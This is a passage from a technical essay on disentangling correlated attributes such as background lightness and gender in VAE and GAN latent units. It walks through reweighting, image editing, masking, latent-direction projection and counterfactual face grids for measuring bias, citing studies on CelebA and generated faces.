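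They tested it on CANDLE, a set of 12,546 computer-generated scenes with deliberate confounding; for example, very large objects never appear indoors. A β-VAE scored 0.85 for robustness but only 0.11 for unconfoundedness. The models reconstructed the backgrounds well but often left out the objects in the foreground.

The score of 0.11 is low partly because the researchers assigned five units to each of six attributes, which would require thirty units if no attributes shared a unit. On dSprites, which has no confounding, the same FactorVAE scored 0.90 with one unit per attribute and 0.60 with two.

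A model can score 0.90 despite a serious failure. dSprites has five attributes and therefore ten pairs, so with one unit per attribute, a score of 0.90 means that one pair shares its unit completely. Träuble and colleagues described the same averaging problem, which occurs here even though the score was designed for confounded data.

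## What happens when real photographs are altered or rebalanced?

Labels alone can't show whether an encoder responds to background or to gender, because the two vary together in the photographs. Researchers can separate the two by choosing photographs with unusual combinations of attributes or by altering the photographs. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) describes the ideal result, in which changing one attribute while the others stay fixed changes only the unit for that attribute.

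### The two-by-two test

A simple test of this kind puts faces of each gender label on light and dark backgrounds, runs the pictures through the encoder, and averages one unit's value in each of the four groups. The value should be the encoder's mean μ, since a random draw around it only adds noise. With invented numbers, the averages might be:

| | Light background | Dark background | Background effect |
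|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Men | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Gender effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

This unit responds mostly to the background. Suppose 80% of the women in the dataset have a light background and only 20% of the men do. The unit's average is then 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 for women and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.0 = 0.16 for men. The raw gap between women and men is 0.68, more than three times the gender effect of 0.2. The extra 0.48 is the background effect of 0.8 multiplied by the 60-percentage-point difference in light backgrounds.

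The effects may also depend on each other. If men on light backgrounds averaged 0.3 instead of 0.8, the background effect would be 0.8 for women and 0.3 for men, and a single average would describe neither group. It is therefore safer to report all four means.

If the researcher puts the same faces on both backgrounds, only the background changes, so the background effect has a clear cause. The cause of the gender effect is unclear because the women and the men are different people who also differ in hair, makeup and age. The 0.2 combines the effects of every difference between the two sets of faces and could come from hair length alone.

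### Choosing and weighting photographs

The least intrusive way to fill the four groups is to select existing photographs, including ones that break the correlation, such as women against dark walls. These photographs look like the ones the model trained on. If the correlation is moderate, there may be plenty that break it. CelebA's test set has 7,715 men, so if 20% had light backgrounds, that group would contain more than 1,500 pictures.

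Stronger correlations leave some groups almost empty. *ExMap* (2024) counts 182 blond men among the 19,867 images in CelebA's validation set. According to *SwordBench* (2026), 99.96% of the 6,642 training images labelled "Mustache" are also labelled "Male", which leaves about three that aren't. Given the error rates in CelebA's labels, all three could be mislabelled.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022), in *Bias Mimicking*, examined the nine pictures labeled as men with heavy makeup in a test set that an earlier study had taken from CelebA's validation images. In four, they couldn't tell whether the person was wearing heavy makeup, and three of the other five showed the same man. They also asked three people to pick the picture with heavy makeup from each of 200 pairs, and on average the answers contradicted CelebA's labels 32.3% of the time. The researchers decided not to use heavy makeup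 as a benchmark.

If a unit's values have a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group, the mean of nine unrelated pictures has a standard error of 0.17, nearly as large as the gender effect in the example. Small groups also make it hard to choose between models. Delzer and Bender found that having too few examples of rare combinations in the validation set made model selection unreliable.

Even with thousands of pictures, groups selected by one attribute can differ in others. Men on light backgrounds might mostly be guests at awards ceremonies, in suits and lit by a flash, while men on dark backgrounds might be singers on stage. The difference between their averages would then include the effects of clothes and lighting. As Suter and colleagues point out, sorting images by an attribute generally doesn't isolate its effect the way changing the attribute does.

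Reweighting uses the same photographs but counts the rarer ones more heavily, so that light and dark backgrounds have equal weight within each gender. In the example, this gives averages of 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men, and the gap shrinks to the correct 0.2. However, reweighting makes the averages less precise. If 200 of 1,000 women have dark backgrounds, the weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average of 640 pictures. Balancing blond and non-blond hair among the 68,261 men in CelebA's training set would give an average about as precise as one from 5,400 pictures. Reweighting also can't remove the suits and the flash, because it doesn't change what any photograph shows.

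### Changing the background

Editing the background of each photograph avoids that problem. The mildest edit makes the wall lighter or darker but keeps its texture and shadows. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) used a similar approach for skin, changing its colour in real photographs with simple mathematical rules. The paper avoided generative editors because they learn from biased celebrity pictures and tend to change other attributes too.

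Recolouring the background has limits. A black stage contains little detail to lighten, and changing a sponsor board's colour does not remove the board. Replacing the background gives more control, but it requires cutting out the person, and the cut itself may affect the unit.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured that damage in *Noise or Signal*. They used pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, sorted into nine classes such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They cut out the main object and pasted it onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random one. One model classified 96.3% of the original pictures correctly, 89.9% of those with a same-class background and 75.6% of those with a random background. The 14.3-point difference between the two pasted sets measures how much the model relied on the kind of background. Without the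 same-class pictures, a researcher might have attributed the whole 20.7-point drop to the background, although part of it probably came from cutting and pasting.

A test of a latent unit needs a similar control. The researcher could paste each face onto a different background of the same lightness as the original and measure how much the unit's value changes. If the value changes as much as it does when the background goes from dark to light, the test provides little evidence about whether the unit responds to lightness.

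Hair is the hardest part to cut out, and some of the old background often stays between the strands. Longer hair has more edge, so this error will tend to be larger for women. Cutting out only the skin and facial features still leaves a gender difference. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) separated faces from hair automatically and found that women's hairstyles more often cover the ears and the sides of the face. The outline of the cut-out therefore carries information about gender, and a unit that responds to the outline could seem to respond to the face.

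The new picture may also look unlike anything in the training data. A face lit for a dark stage looks odd in front of a bright wall, and real photographs rarely have completely uniform white or black backgrounds. Using several backgrounds helps. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, placed cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise with a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, as in natural images. With a VAE, decoding the altered pictures is also useful. If the reconstruction doesn't preserve the person or shows a different wall, the unit's value is hard to interpret.

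### Covering part of the picture

A seemingly simpler test is to mask part of the photograph, covering the background to see whether the unit still distinguishes women from men, or covering the person to see whether it still distinguishes light from dark walls. However, the network can respond to the mask itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet pictures. A standard convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image, responded to the pattern of black squares and began to classify the pictures as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to what remained visible.

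One remedy is to use a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Its answers stayed sensible when patches were left out. The other is to retrain the convolutional network, which improved when it was retrained on pictures with half of the patches blacked out at random. Neither remedy is ideal for studying a latent unit, because a convolutional encoder can't skip part of an image, and retraining produces a new model whose units may encode different attributes from those in the original model.

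Another difficulty is that a blacked-out background is still a dark background. If a unit responds to lightness, blacking out the wall will lower its value just as a dark curtain would. Using grey doesn't avoid the problem, since every fill has some colour. Covering the background is therefore best understood as replacing every background with the same one. In the two-by-two example, giving everyone a black background would reduce the gap between women and men from 0.68 to 0.2.

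*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* showed that gender can often still be predicted from the rest of the picture when the person is covered, so a remaining gap between women and men doesn't mean the mask failed.

### Changing the face and keeping the background

Testing the effect of gender requires changing a person's apparent gender while keeping the rest of the photograph the same. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 48 photographs of people at work to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images or match them to text. They used an image-editing model to make ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of two genders and five racial categories, and instructed it to change only the face.

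The edits mostly affected the face, where pixels changed by 0.141 on average, compared with 0.022 elsewhere. The changes outside the face could still affect a background unit, because small changes across a large wall can add up. Pasting the original background back around the edited person would remove most of these changes. The expression also differed from the usual one for that photograph in 12.1% of the versions.

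The edits left clothes and posture unchanged, so some pictures combined a feminine face with a masculine-looking body, or the reverse. The models' salary judgments had a gender gap of 0.112 when the edited gender matched the gender in the original photograph and 0.148 when it didn't. Some of the larger gap may come from the mismatch between face and body. Such mismatches would matter less in CelebA's tightly cropped pictures, though hair can cause a similar problem.

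An editor trained on CelebA may fail at the edits most important to the test. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that such an editor kept the original features when researchers tried to add beards to women. When they tried to change gender, it also changed correlated features such as makeup. A researcher who didn't check the results could end up with a "women with beards" group made up of women without beards.

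### How far small alterations move bias scores

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that features other than the person affect measurements involving gender. The researchers first examined which of these features predict the gender label in four collections of everyday photographs. They balanced the numbers of women and men, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

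| Collection | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

The colour classifier was given only an 8 × 8 pixel version of each picture, and the object classifier only a list of detected objects. To test the background, the researchers covered the person with a black box, which still reveals the person's size and position. Lighting was almost useless for prediction except in PHASE.

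The researchers then altered each feature at three strengths, shifting hue or brightness by up to 30 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurring the background. People shown a sample of the most strongly altered pictures still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time.

For models that answer questions, the bias score was the difference between how often they said "yes" about men and about women, for example when asked whether the person was selfish. The weakest alterations changed this score by up to 175%, and the strongest by up to 203%. For models that match pictures to text, the score measured how unequally women and men appeared among the 1,000 best matches, and it changed by up to 43% with weak alterations and 51% with strong ones. Blurring the background caused the largest changes.

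The percentage shifts for the question-answering models sound more dramatic than the underlying changes. *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* lists the raw scores, which show that the 175% shift was a change from −0.92 to −2.53 percentage points. The 51% shift is more substantial, roughly equivalent to the more common gender rising from 60% to 65% of the matches. Random variation can also produce large percentages when a score starts near zero, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because changes in brightness moved these models' scores by less than 10%.

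Hirota and colleagues conclude that a benchmark without such features is not feasible in practice, because nobody can label and balance all of them. They recommend reporting each bias score together with its sensitivity to these alterations. The same practice would suit latent units but would need different alterations. Blurring a wall barely changes its average colour, so the activation of a unit that encodes only background colour would hardly change. The brightness shifts were also much smaller than the difference between a dark curtain and a white wall.

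### Attention maps and resampled training data

Instead of altering the picture, Serianni and colleagues looked at which regions a classifier uses. Their method starts from GradCAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each region contributes to the output, and produces a heatmap. They scale two maps, A and B, so that each sums to 1, and compare them with

$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{A_{ij}+B_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

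The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. One can use it to compare the heatmaps of two attributes, or a heatmap with a mask that outlines part of the picture.

They first tested the score on the waterbirds and landbirds, where they could control how often birds appeared on their usual background. As that share rose from 50% to 100%, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap between the heatmap and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. They say the two decreases match almost exactly in proportion, but relative to their starting values, accuracy fell by 74% and overlap by 42%. The score detects the growing reliance on the background but doesn't directly measure how many mistakes result.

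In CelebA, the classifiers' predictions for blond and wavy hair had similar correlations with those for "Male" (0.34 and 0.37, ignoring the sign), but the heatmap for blond hair overlapped more with the one for "Male" (0.72, compared with 0.65 for wavy hair). The two hair heatmaps differed mainly around the eyes and nose, which the blond-hair classifier used more.

Serianni and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on subsets of equal size in which the correlation between the hair label and "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. As the correlation weakened, the overlap shrank for wavy hair but hardly changed for blond hair. They suggest that an unlabelled confounder connects blond hair with "Male", in which case balancing the labels wouldn't remove the bias.

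This is plausible, but the heatmaps can't identify the confounder. The classifier might use the area near the eyes because eyebrow colour helps to predict hair colour, which would have little to do with gender. Attention maps show which regions a model uses, but not which colour, shape or texture it uses there. In one example from the paper, the maps for "Eyeglasses" and "Male" overlapped strongly (0.86) although the predictions were only weakly correlated (0.26). Gender classifiers trained only on people with glasses relied mainly on the mouth. The original overlap had arisen because both attributes have useful features around the eyes.

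Resampling could also test whether a VAE unit mixes hair colour and gender because the two are correlated in the training data. If so, the mixing should weaken in models trained on data without that correlation. But discarding images until all four combinations of blond hair and gender are equally common would leave only 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images. Repeating images of blond men instead would show each one about 52 times, and Qraitem and colleagues warn that repetition encourages overfitting.

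Removing a correlation doesn't require groups of equal size, so their own method keeps every image of one class and removes images from the other until both have the same proportion of men. In CelebA, it can keep all the blond people, every non-blond woman and about 4,340 non-blond men, which leaves roughly 100,000 images with no correlation between the blond and male labels.

With this solution, only 5.7% of the remaining people are men, which is a drawback for a VAE. Gender then varies much less across the dataset, and the compression penalty may leave no unit to encode it, as in the linear model. A researcher who saw the mixed unit disappear might conclude that the attributes had separated, when the model had stopped encoding one of them. To help distinguish separation from lost encoding, a comparison model could be trained on the same number of images, with the same proportion of men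 but a correlation as close to the original as possible. Both models need several random starts, since units can differ between training runs.

### From classifiers to latent units

Hirota et al. and Serianni et al. tested classifiers and vision-language models, so their results don't measure how often a VAE's units mix background with gender. Researchers can apply the same procedures to a VAE, because a unit's mean is a number, like a classifier's output. They can record how the mean changes when the background changes, or calculate a heatmap for the mean and compare it with a mask of the background.

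The heatmap would work better here than for eyeglasses, because the wall and the face are in different parts of the image. Serianni and colleagues didn't try this on CelebA, where they left out the large masks for background, skin and clothing. But the heatmap would highlight both regions for a unit that responds to the brightness of the whole picture, so that unit would look much like one that responds separately to walls and faces. Recolouring the background alone and then the face alone could help distinguish the two kinds of unit.

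Unlike a classifier, a VAE has to reconstruct the background even when it doesn't help identify the object. When Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on objects with random backgrounds, the classifiers learned to ignore the backgrounds almost completely, scoring 15% on backgrounds alone when guessing would give 11%. If a VAE were trained on the same pictures, some of its units should still respond to the backgrounds. Such a unit isn't in itself a sign of bias, so the important test is whether it also responds when only the face changes.

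These tests all examine the encoder, so they show encoding in the input sense. They do not show whether raising the value of a pure background unit also makes the decoder change the face.

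## Can generated faces vary one attribute at a time?

With a GAN, a researcher can generate a face, shift its latent code slightly, and generate a second face that ideally differs in only one attribute. How well this works depends on the direction of the shift. Such pairs are harder to get from real photographs, because cutting a person out of a photograph leaves traces around the hair, and CelebA has almost no men in heavy makeup.

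### How to find a direction

In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) describe a method that many later studies build on. The team used a GAN trained on CelebA-HQ to generate 500,000 faces from random codes of 512 numbers each. A classifier trained on CelebA's labels then scored each face for smile, age, gender, eyeglasses and the direction the head was turned. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and used most of them to fit a linear boundary between the two groups of codes.

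The boundary would be a line if each code had two numbers, but with 512 it is a hyperplane. Its normal, a vector n of length 1 at right angles to it, is the latent direction. Replacing a code z with z + αn makes the attribute stronger if α is positive and weaker if α is negative.

The boundaries correctly sorted more than 95% of the held-out faces with extreme scores. On the remaining 480,000 faces, many of them ambiguous, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for head direction. Edits looked convincing near the boundary, but more than about five units away from it, the face no longer looked like the same person.

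### Why the direction inherits correlations

Random GAN codes usually consist of independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. If each attribute's score rises steadily along its own direction, the correlation between two attributes across the generated faces is

$$\operatorname{corr}(n_1\cdot z,\; n_2\cdot z) = n_1\cdot n_2$$

The right-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A GAN that imitates its training photographs well will generate faces with the same correlations, so under these assumptions the directions have to overlap. The measurements agree fairly closely with this prediction (high scores mean older, male, smiling or wearing glasses):

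| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

A longer version of the same work, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), also measured the correlations in the training photographs and found them very close to those in the generated faces.

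More data would therefore not remove the overlap, since it is not a fitting error. The earlier distinction between a probe's weights and its pattern doesn't help either, because the two coincide when the numbers in the code are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Moving a face along the age direction also moves it about half as far towards "male", and in the published examples, women's faces tended to turn into men's as they aged.

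### Removing a second attribute

To change one attribute and keep another fixed, Shen and colleagues subtract the overlap:

$$n_1 - (n_1\cdot n_2)\,n_2$$

Suppose a code has only two numbers, the direction for a more feminine face is n₁ = (0.6, 0.8), and the direction for a lighter background is n₂ = (1, 0). Their dot product is 0.6, so a step along n₁ raises the gender score by 1 and the background score by 0.6. The formula gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). A step along this vector leaves the background score unchanged and raises the gender score by 0.64. Raising the gender score by 1 takes a step of (0, 1.25), which is 25% longer than the original step and so moves the code further into the region where faces start to break down.

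Holding two attributes fixed requires more care if their directions overlap. With the cosines in the table, subtracting the gender and age overlaps separately from the eyeglasses direction would remove too much, and adding glasses would then make the face slightly more feminine. The correct calculation is to subtract 0.44 of the gender direction and 0.16 of the age direction, rather than 0.52 and 0.38. Shen and colleagues do this by removing the projection onto the whole plane spanned by the two directions.

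The formula needs n₂, so it can't remove an attribute that nobody has labelled or measured. When Shen and colleagues changed gender while holding eyeglasses and age fixed, the hair in one example blended into the background. They suggest that adding a background predictor as a further condition might help.

Removing one attribute from a direction can even introduce a change in another. Suppose gender overlaps with hair length by 0.6, hair length overlaps with background lightness by 0.5, and gender doesn't overlap with background lightness at all. Moving along the original gender direction then doesn't change background lightness. Once we remove hair length, a full step towards a feminine face darkens the background by 0.47. In this example, women tend to have longer hair and longer hair goes with lighter backgrounds, but women and men have equally light backgrounds overall. Among people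 with equally long hair, the women must therefore have darker backgrounds.

The missing direction is easy to find for background colour. A researcher can generate as many faces as needed, average the pixels in the top corners of each, and fit a regression that predicts this average from each face's code. Attributes that require human judgement take more work, but not a huge amount. Shen and colleagues found a direction for image quality after labelling 4,000 flawed faces by hand.

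### When the directions look separate but aren't

StyleGAN, a later face generator, converts the random code into a second code, in a space called W, and builds the image from that. Shen and colleagues studied a version trained on FFHQ. In W, almost all the attribute directions were perpendicular, although the attributes were correlated in the photographs. Moving a face along the age direction still added eyeglasses.

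Projection doesn't help in this case because the two directions have almost no overlap to subtract. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned an age direction that includes eyeglasses but is still perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. Codes in W don't follow a standard normal distribution, so the cosine no longer has to match the correlation. A cosine near zero in W is therefore weak evidence that two attributes are separate.

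A more direct check is to edit the faces and score them again. Shen and colleagues did this in the longer version of their paper, using 2,000 generated faces per model. In the GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, adding eyeglasses raised the age score considerably, while raising age barely affected the eyeglasses score. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't reveal this difference. However, the scores came from a classifier trained on CelebA's labels. If that classifier treats glasses as a sign of age, adding them will raise the age score even when the face looks no older to a viewer.

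Another way to protect the background in StyleGAN is to change the code in only some of the 18 layers that receive it. Changing gender in just the third and fourth layers raised the gender score by 0.44, compared with 0.45 for all 18 layers. The same change in the last ten layers, which mainly control texture such as skin colour and background, had no measurable effect on the score. A gender edit in only the two early layers might therefore leave the wall's colour mostly intact, but Shen and colleagues didn't measure the background.

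### Testing a smile classifier

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues used such directions to look for bias in a classifier. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, they trained one network to detect smiles in CelebA and a GAN to generate CelebA-like faces. They measured how much the smile score changes, on average, when a face moves along an attribute's direction d:

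$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

G is the generator and f is the classifier's smile score, from 0 to 1. They also counted how often the classification flipped between "smiling" and "not smiling".

The classifier was right on 89.3% of CelebA's test images, but its errors differed between faces with and without the heavy makeup label. Among people labelled as wearing heavy makeup, it classified 19.0% of the unsmiling faces as smiling and missed 4.1% of the smiles. Among the others, the figures were 12.3% and 9.8%. Makeup might push the classifier towards "smiling", but nearly everyone in the makeup group is a woman, so hair, jewellery or age could be responsible instead.

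The generated faces were meant to show which attributes affect the classifier's smile score. The score changed with several attributes, including makeup, youth and beard stubble, although the mouths looked almost unchanged to the researchers. The effect was larger for faces whose original scores were near the classifier's threshold.

Moving along the "Heavy Makeup" direction also changed beards and hair, even though the researchers had tried to balance the "Male" label when fitting the directions. CelebA has too few men in heavy makeup for this to work well. A change in the smile score along this direction could therefore come from the makeup, the beard or the hair. The researchers propose asking people which differences they see between two faces generated along a direction, but they relied on their own inspection and left the larger study for later.

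They chose not to manipulate "Male" because the label treats gender as binary and visible, and they think reporting results by it would condone a classification that harms people who don't fit it. Another reason is that CelebA's celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. A "Male" direction would change several features that viewers commonly read as signs of gender, and publishing the pictures could suggest that women and men do and should look like that. They recommend manipulating observable characteristics instead.

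This second reason matters for latent units even if one doesn't share the ethical concern. As in the two-by-two test, we couldn't tell from a unit's response to the whole bundle which feature caused it. We would learn more by changing the features one at a time, if the generator can do that.

### Grids of faces that people have checked

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, by Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, uses StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. The researchers assumed the generator would sometimes fail, and had people record what each picture actually showed. They first generated 5,000 faces, which online annotators rated for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake they looked. The researchers then fitted a direction for each attribute except fakeness and made it perpendicular to the other attributes' normals. Shortening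 the hair had also made faces more masculine, but this effect was much less apparent after the correction.

The researchers then built 1,000 grids of eight faces each. For each grid, they took a random code and moved it to where the boundaries for gender, skin colour and hair length meet, so that the face was neutral in all three. From there they generated all eight combinations of masculine or feminine gender, light or dark skin, and short or medium-length hair.

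Annotators rated these 8,000 faces as well. The study collected five answers to each of eight questions for 13,000 images, a total of 520,000 ratings, in about ten hours. At 1.2 cents each, the ratings cost roughly $6,200. The study used the ratings rather than the intended edits as ground truth, so if the generator was supposed to make a woman but annotators saw a man, the face counted as a man's.

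The researchers removed faces that looked fake or fell between categories, leaving 5,713, and then removed children and teenagers, leaving 5,335. This improves the labels but weakens the matching, since some grids must have lost some of their eight faces.

They used the faces to test two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. For comparison, they also tested the classifiers on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of politicians from six countries. On those portraits, both classifiers made significantly more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with any other group, as commercial systems had in an earlier study. This seems to show that skin colour and gender together cause the errors.

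Results on the generated faces suggested different causes for the errors. Both classifiers still made more errors on women, but changing only the skin colour had no consistent effect. Women with shorter hair were misclassified more often, whereas hair length hardly mattered for men. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects in a regression with all the rated attributes, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

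The researchers think the portraits were misleading because hair length and skin colour were correlated in them. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, so errors caused by short hair showed up mostly among dark-skinned women. The results from the portraits suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while the results from the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour.

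The gap in the portraits is still real for the women in them, but the generated faces cast doubt on its cause. The researchers themselves found a weakness in this evidence. The generator tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women. A gender classifier could use the earrings to recognize these women more easily, which would hide a real disadvantage. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression couldn't correct for them. I therefore find the evidence that hair length matters more convincing than the evidence that skin colour doesn't.

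In another leftover correlation, lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, perhaps because long-haired men in the training photographs tend to have one. The beard may have kept the classifiers from mistaking long-haired men for women. Here the annotators had rated facial hair, so the regression could at least take it into account.

Researchers studying latent units could build similar grids that vary gender and background lightness, and run the two-by-two test on them. They would still need the ratings, and their list of questions should include jewellery and clothing.

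### Searching for an attribute nobody has named

All these methods need someone to suspect an attribute first. Li and Xu (2021) tried to remove that requirement in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*. Instead of fitting a direction to labels, their method searches the generator's code space for a direction that makes a classifier's output change as much as possible along a row of N images:

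$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left|p_{i+1}-p_i\right|$$

Here p_i is the classifier's output for image i. Without a penalty, the search for a gender classifier's bias would find gender itself, so a penalty discourages overlap with the direction for the classifier's target and with any attributes already known to matter. People then look at the resulting rows of images and name what changes.

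To find out whether the search works, Li and Xu began with datasets whose attributes they knew, the white shapes of dSprites and the photographed toys of SmallNORB. They created 480 test cases by training classifiers on skewed samples, for example with mostly large hearts and small squares, so that they knew which attribute each classifier had wrongly learned to use. They compared the direction the search found with the true one:

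| Average cosine, ignoring the sign | SmallNORB | dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| With the attribute the search should find | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| With the classifier's target, which it should avoid | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Measured by cosine, the search avoided the target well but came no closer to the right attribute than chance. The codes had only ten units, and a random direction in ten dimensions has an average cosine of 0.26 with any given direction. The paper presents the result as accurate discovery because the upper figures exceed the lower ones and competing methods did worse on that difference. The cosine may understate the search's accuracy, since units that carry no information can take up part of the direction without changing the image. The example rows did show the right attribute changing.

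The correct answer isn't known for real faces, so Li and Xu constructed a substitute. They took existing directions for age, smile, eyeglasses and head pose, measured how much each one changed a gender classifier's output, and treated the attribute with the largest effect as the correct answer. In the examples they show, that attribute was pose. The average cosine with this substitute was 0.06 for the classifier trained on CelebA and 0.17 for the one trained on FFHQ, compared with about 0.04 for a random direction in 512 dimensions. The 0.17 average comes mostly from a single combination of classifier and generator, which scored 0.28.

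With the substitute, the evaluation also counts the search as a failure if it finds an unlisted attribute that affects the classifier more than pose does, even though the search is meant to find unlisted attributes.

The naming test, in which ten people named the most noticeable change in rows of faces, is more informative. Li and Xu set the search to avoid age, smile, eyeglasses and pose. In two of the four combinations of classifier and generator, most answers were baldness or hair length (68% and 52%). In the third, half the answers were lighting. In the fourth, the most common answer was age (42%), which the search was supposed to avoid. Along the rows printed in the paper, the classifier's probability of "male" changed by 10 to 16 percentage points.

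The discovered directions also mixed attributes. One that Li and Xu call "lighting" changed beards too, so the classifier may have responded to the beard. Another made men balder and women's hair shorter.

The same search could be applied to a latent unit by replacing the classifier's output with the unit's mean. For a supposed gender unit, the penalty would steer the search away from gender and might reveal that the wall in the background also affects the unit. But if background and gender overlap in the generator, the penalty also discourages part of the background direction, so it would be worth trying both a weak and a strong penalty.

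### What remains in carefully controlled faces

CausalFace is among the most carefully controlled sets of generated faces. Its makers started from 100 random faces and used the method of Balakrishnan and colleagues to turn each into six people, a woman and a man in each of three racial categories. They then varied age, smile, lighting and pose. They used nine annotations per attribute for each image to help check that the edits had worked and that the face still looked like the same person.

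Hausladen, Knott and colleagues used 18,000 of these images in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* and looked for differences that the ratings might have missed. Smiling was slightly correlated with brightness, which they corrected by rescaling the images. They also compared the woman and the man from each starting face and recorded which was darker at each pixel. The largest differences were in the hair and beard regions, as expected, but the background was also slightly darker for women and the clothing slightly darker for men. Backgrounds also differed by race, and were lightest behind Asian faces and darkest behind White faces.

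The paper reports gender differences in brightness of at most 4%. However, its formula measures how often a pixel is darker, not how much darker it is. If the 4% is really a difference in frequency, a typical background pixel is darker for the woman in about 52 of 100 pairs, which could easily happen by chance at any one pixel.

Even a true difference of 4% in brightness would matter for some units. The value of the invented unit from the two-by-two test rises by 0.8 from a dark wall to a light one and by 0.2 from a man to a woman. If the light walls are brighter by 60% of the full scale and the unit's value rises in proportion to brightness, walls that are 4% darker behind the women would lower its value for them by about 0.05, reducing the measured gender effect from 0.2 to 0.15. A unit that responded to the wall in the same way but not to gender would show a gender effect of −0.05, which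 would be statistically significant with enough generated faces. Pasting the same background behind both versions of each face would remove most of this error but would bring back the problem of cutting around the hair.

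## Can other training methods separate correlated attributes?

Researchers can use generated and edited faces to test an existing model. They can also change how a model learns, so that background and gender end up in separate units, or correct the units afterwards. Correlated photographs alone aren't enough to determine the right separation, so these methods need extra information, which may be labels, pairs of related images, or at least an assumption about which combinations of attributes can occur.

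### A few labels after training

Two entangled units can together hold all the information about two attributes, even if neither unit represents one attribute alone. In the linear example, the units 0.98*b* + 0.19*g* and 0.98*g* − 0.19*b* both mix background and gendered appearance. Subtracting 0.19 times the second unit from 0.98 times the first cancels the gendered appearance and leaves the background. A researcher who knows the true attributes of some images can find such multipliers by regression.

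Träuble and colleagues used this idea to repair their Shapes3D models, in which object size and viewing angle shared two units. They took the true size and angle of a small number of images and trained a classifier to find the unit that mattered most for each attribute. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts both attributes from those two units, and replaced the units' values with the predictions.

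With 100 labelled images, the pair's average entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation (about 0.8) and from 0.26 to 0.10 at a correlation of about 0.4. Models trained on data without the correlation score 0.08. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation was still 0.15, so most of the remaining entanglement doesn't come from a shortage of labels.

The repair fails when no two units encode the pair of correlated attributes separately from the other attributes. It also fails for categories without a natural order, such as object colours. A more flexible function than linear regression can help in both cases. The first problem is serious for faces, because gendered appearance involves hair, makeup and face shape, which a model may encode across many units.

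Labels also can't restore information that the model has discarded. In the linear example, the first unit's correlation with gendered appearance is 0.38, so if the model keeps only that unit, the best regression recovers about 14% of the variance in gendered appearance. The decoder still takes the old units as input, so a researcher has to convert values of the corrected units back to the old ones before decoding a traversal.

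### Pairs of images

When two images differ in only one attribute, all the changes between them belong to that attribute. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 β-VAEs on such pairs from Shapes3D, without labels for which attribute had changed. For each pair, the method compares the two latent codes unit by unit. It treats the units that differ least as unchanged, replaces their values with the average for the two images, and reconstructs both images.

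In the linear example, this procedure penalizes a tilted code. Suppose two photographs show the same face, but one background is lighter by one standard deviation. Most of the difference appears in the first unit, and a little in the second. Once averaging removes the difference in the second unit, the two reconstructed faces differ by almost 0.4 standard deviations. The model can avoid this error by making the second unit unaffected by changes in the background.

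The 360 models were much better disentangled than those trained without pairs, and often had a perfect DCI score regardless of the correlation's strength. The pairs achieved this while preserving the correlation between object size and viewing angle. When an object's size changed within a pair, the researchers drew the new size from those that normally went with the viewing angle, so the change was usually small.

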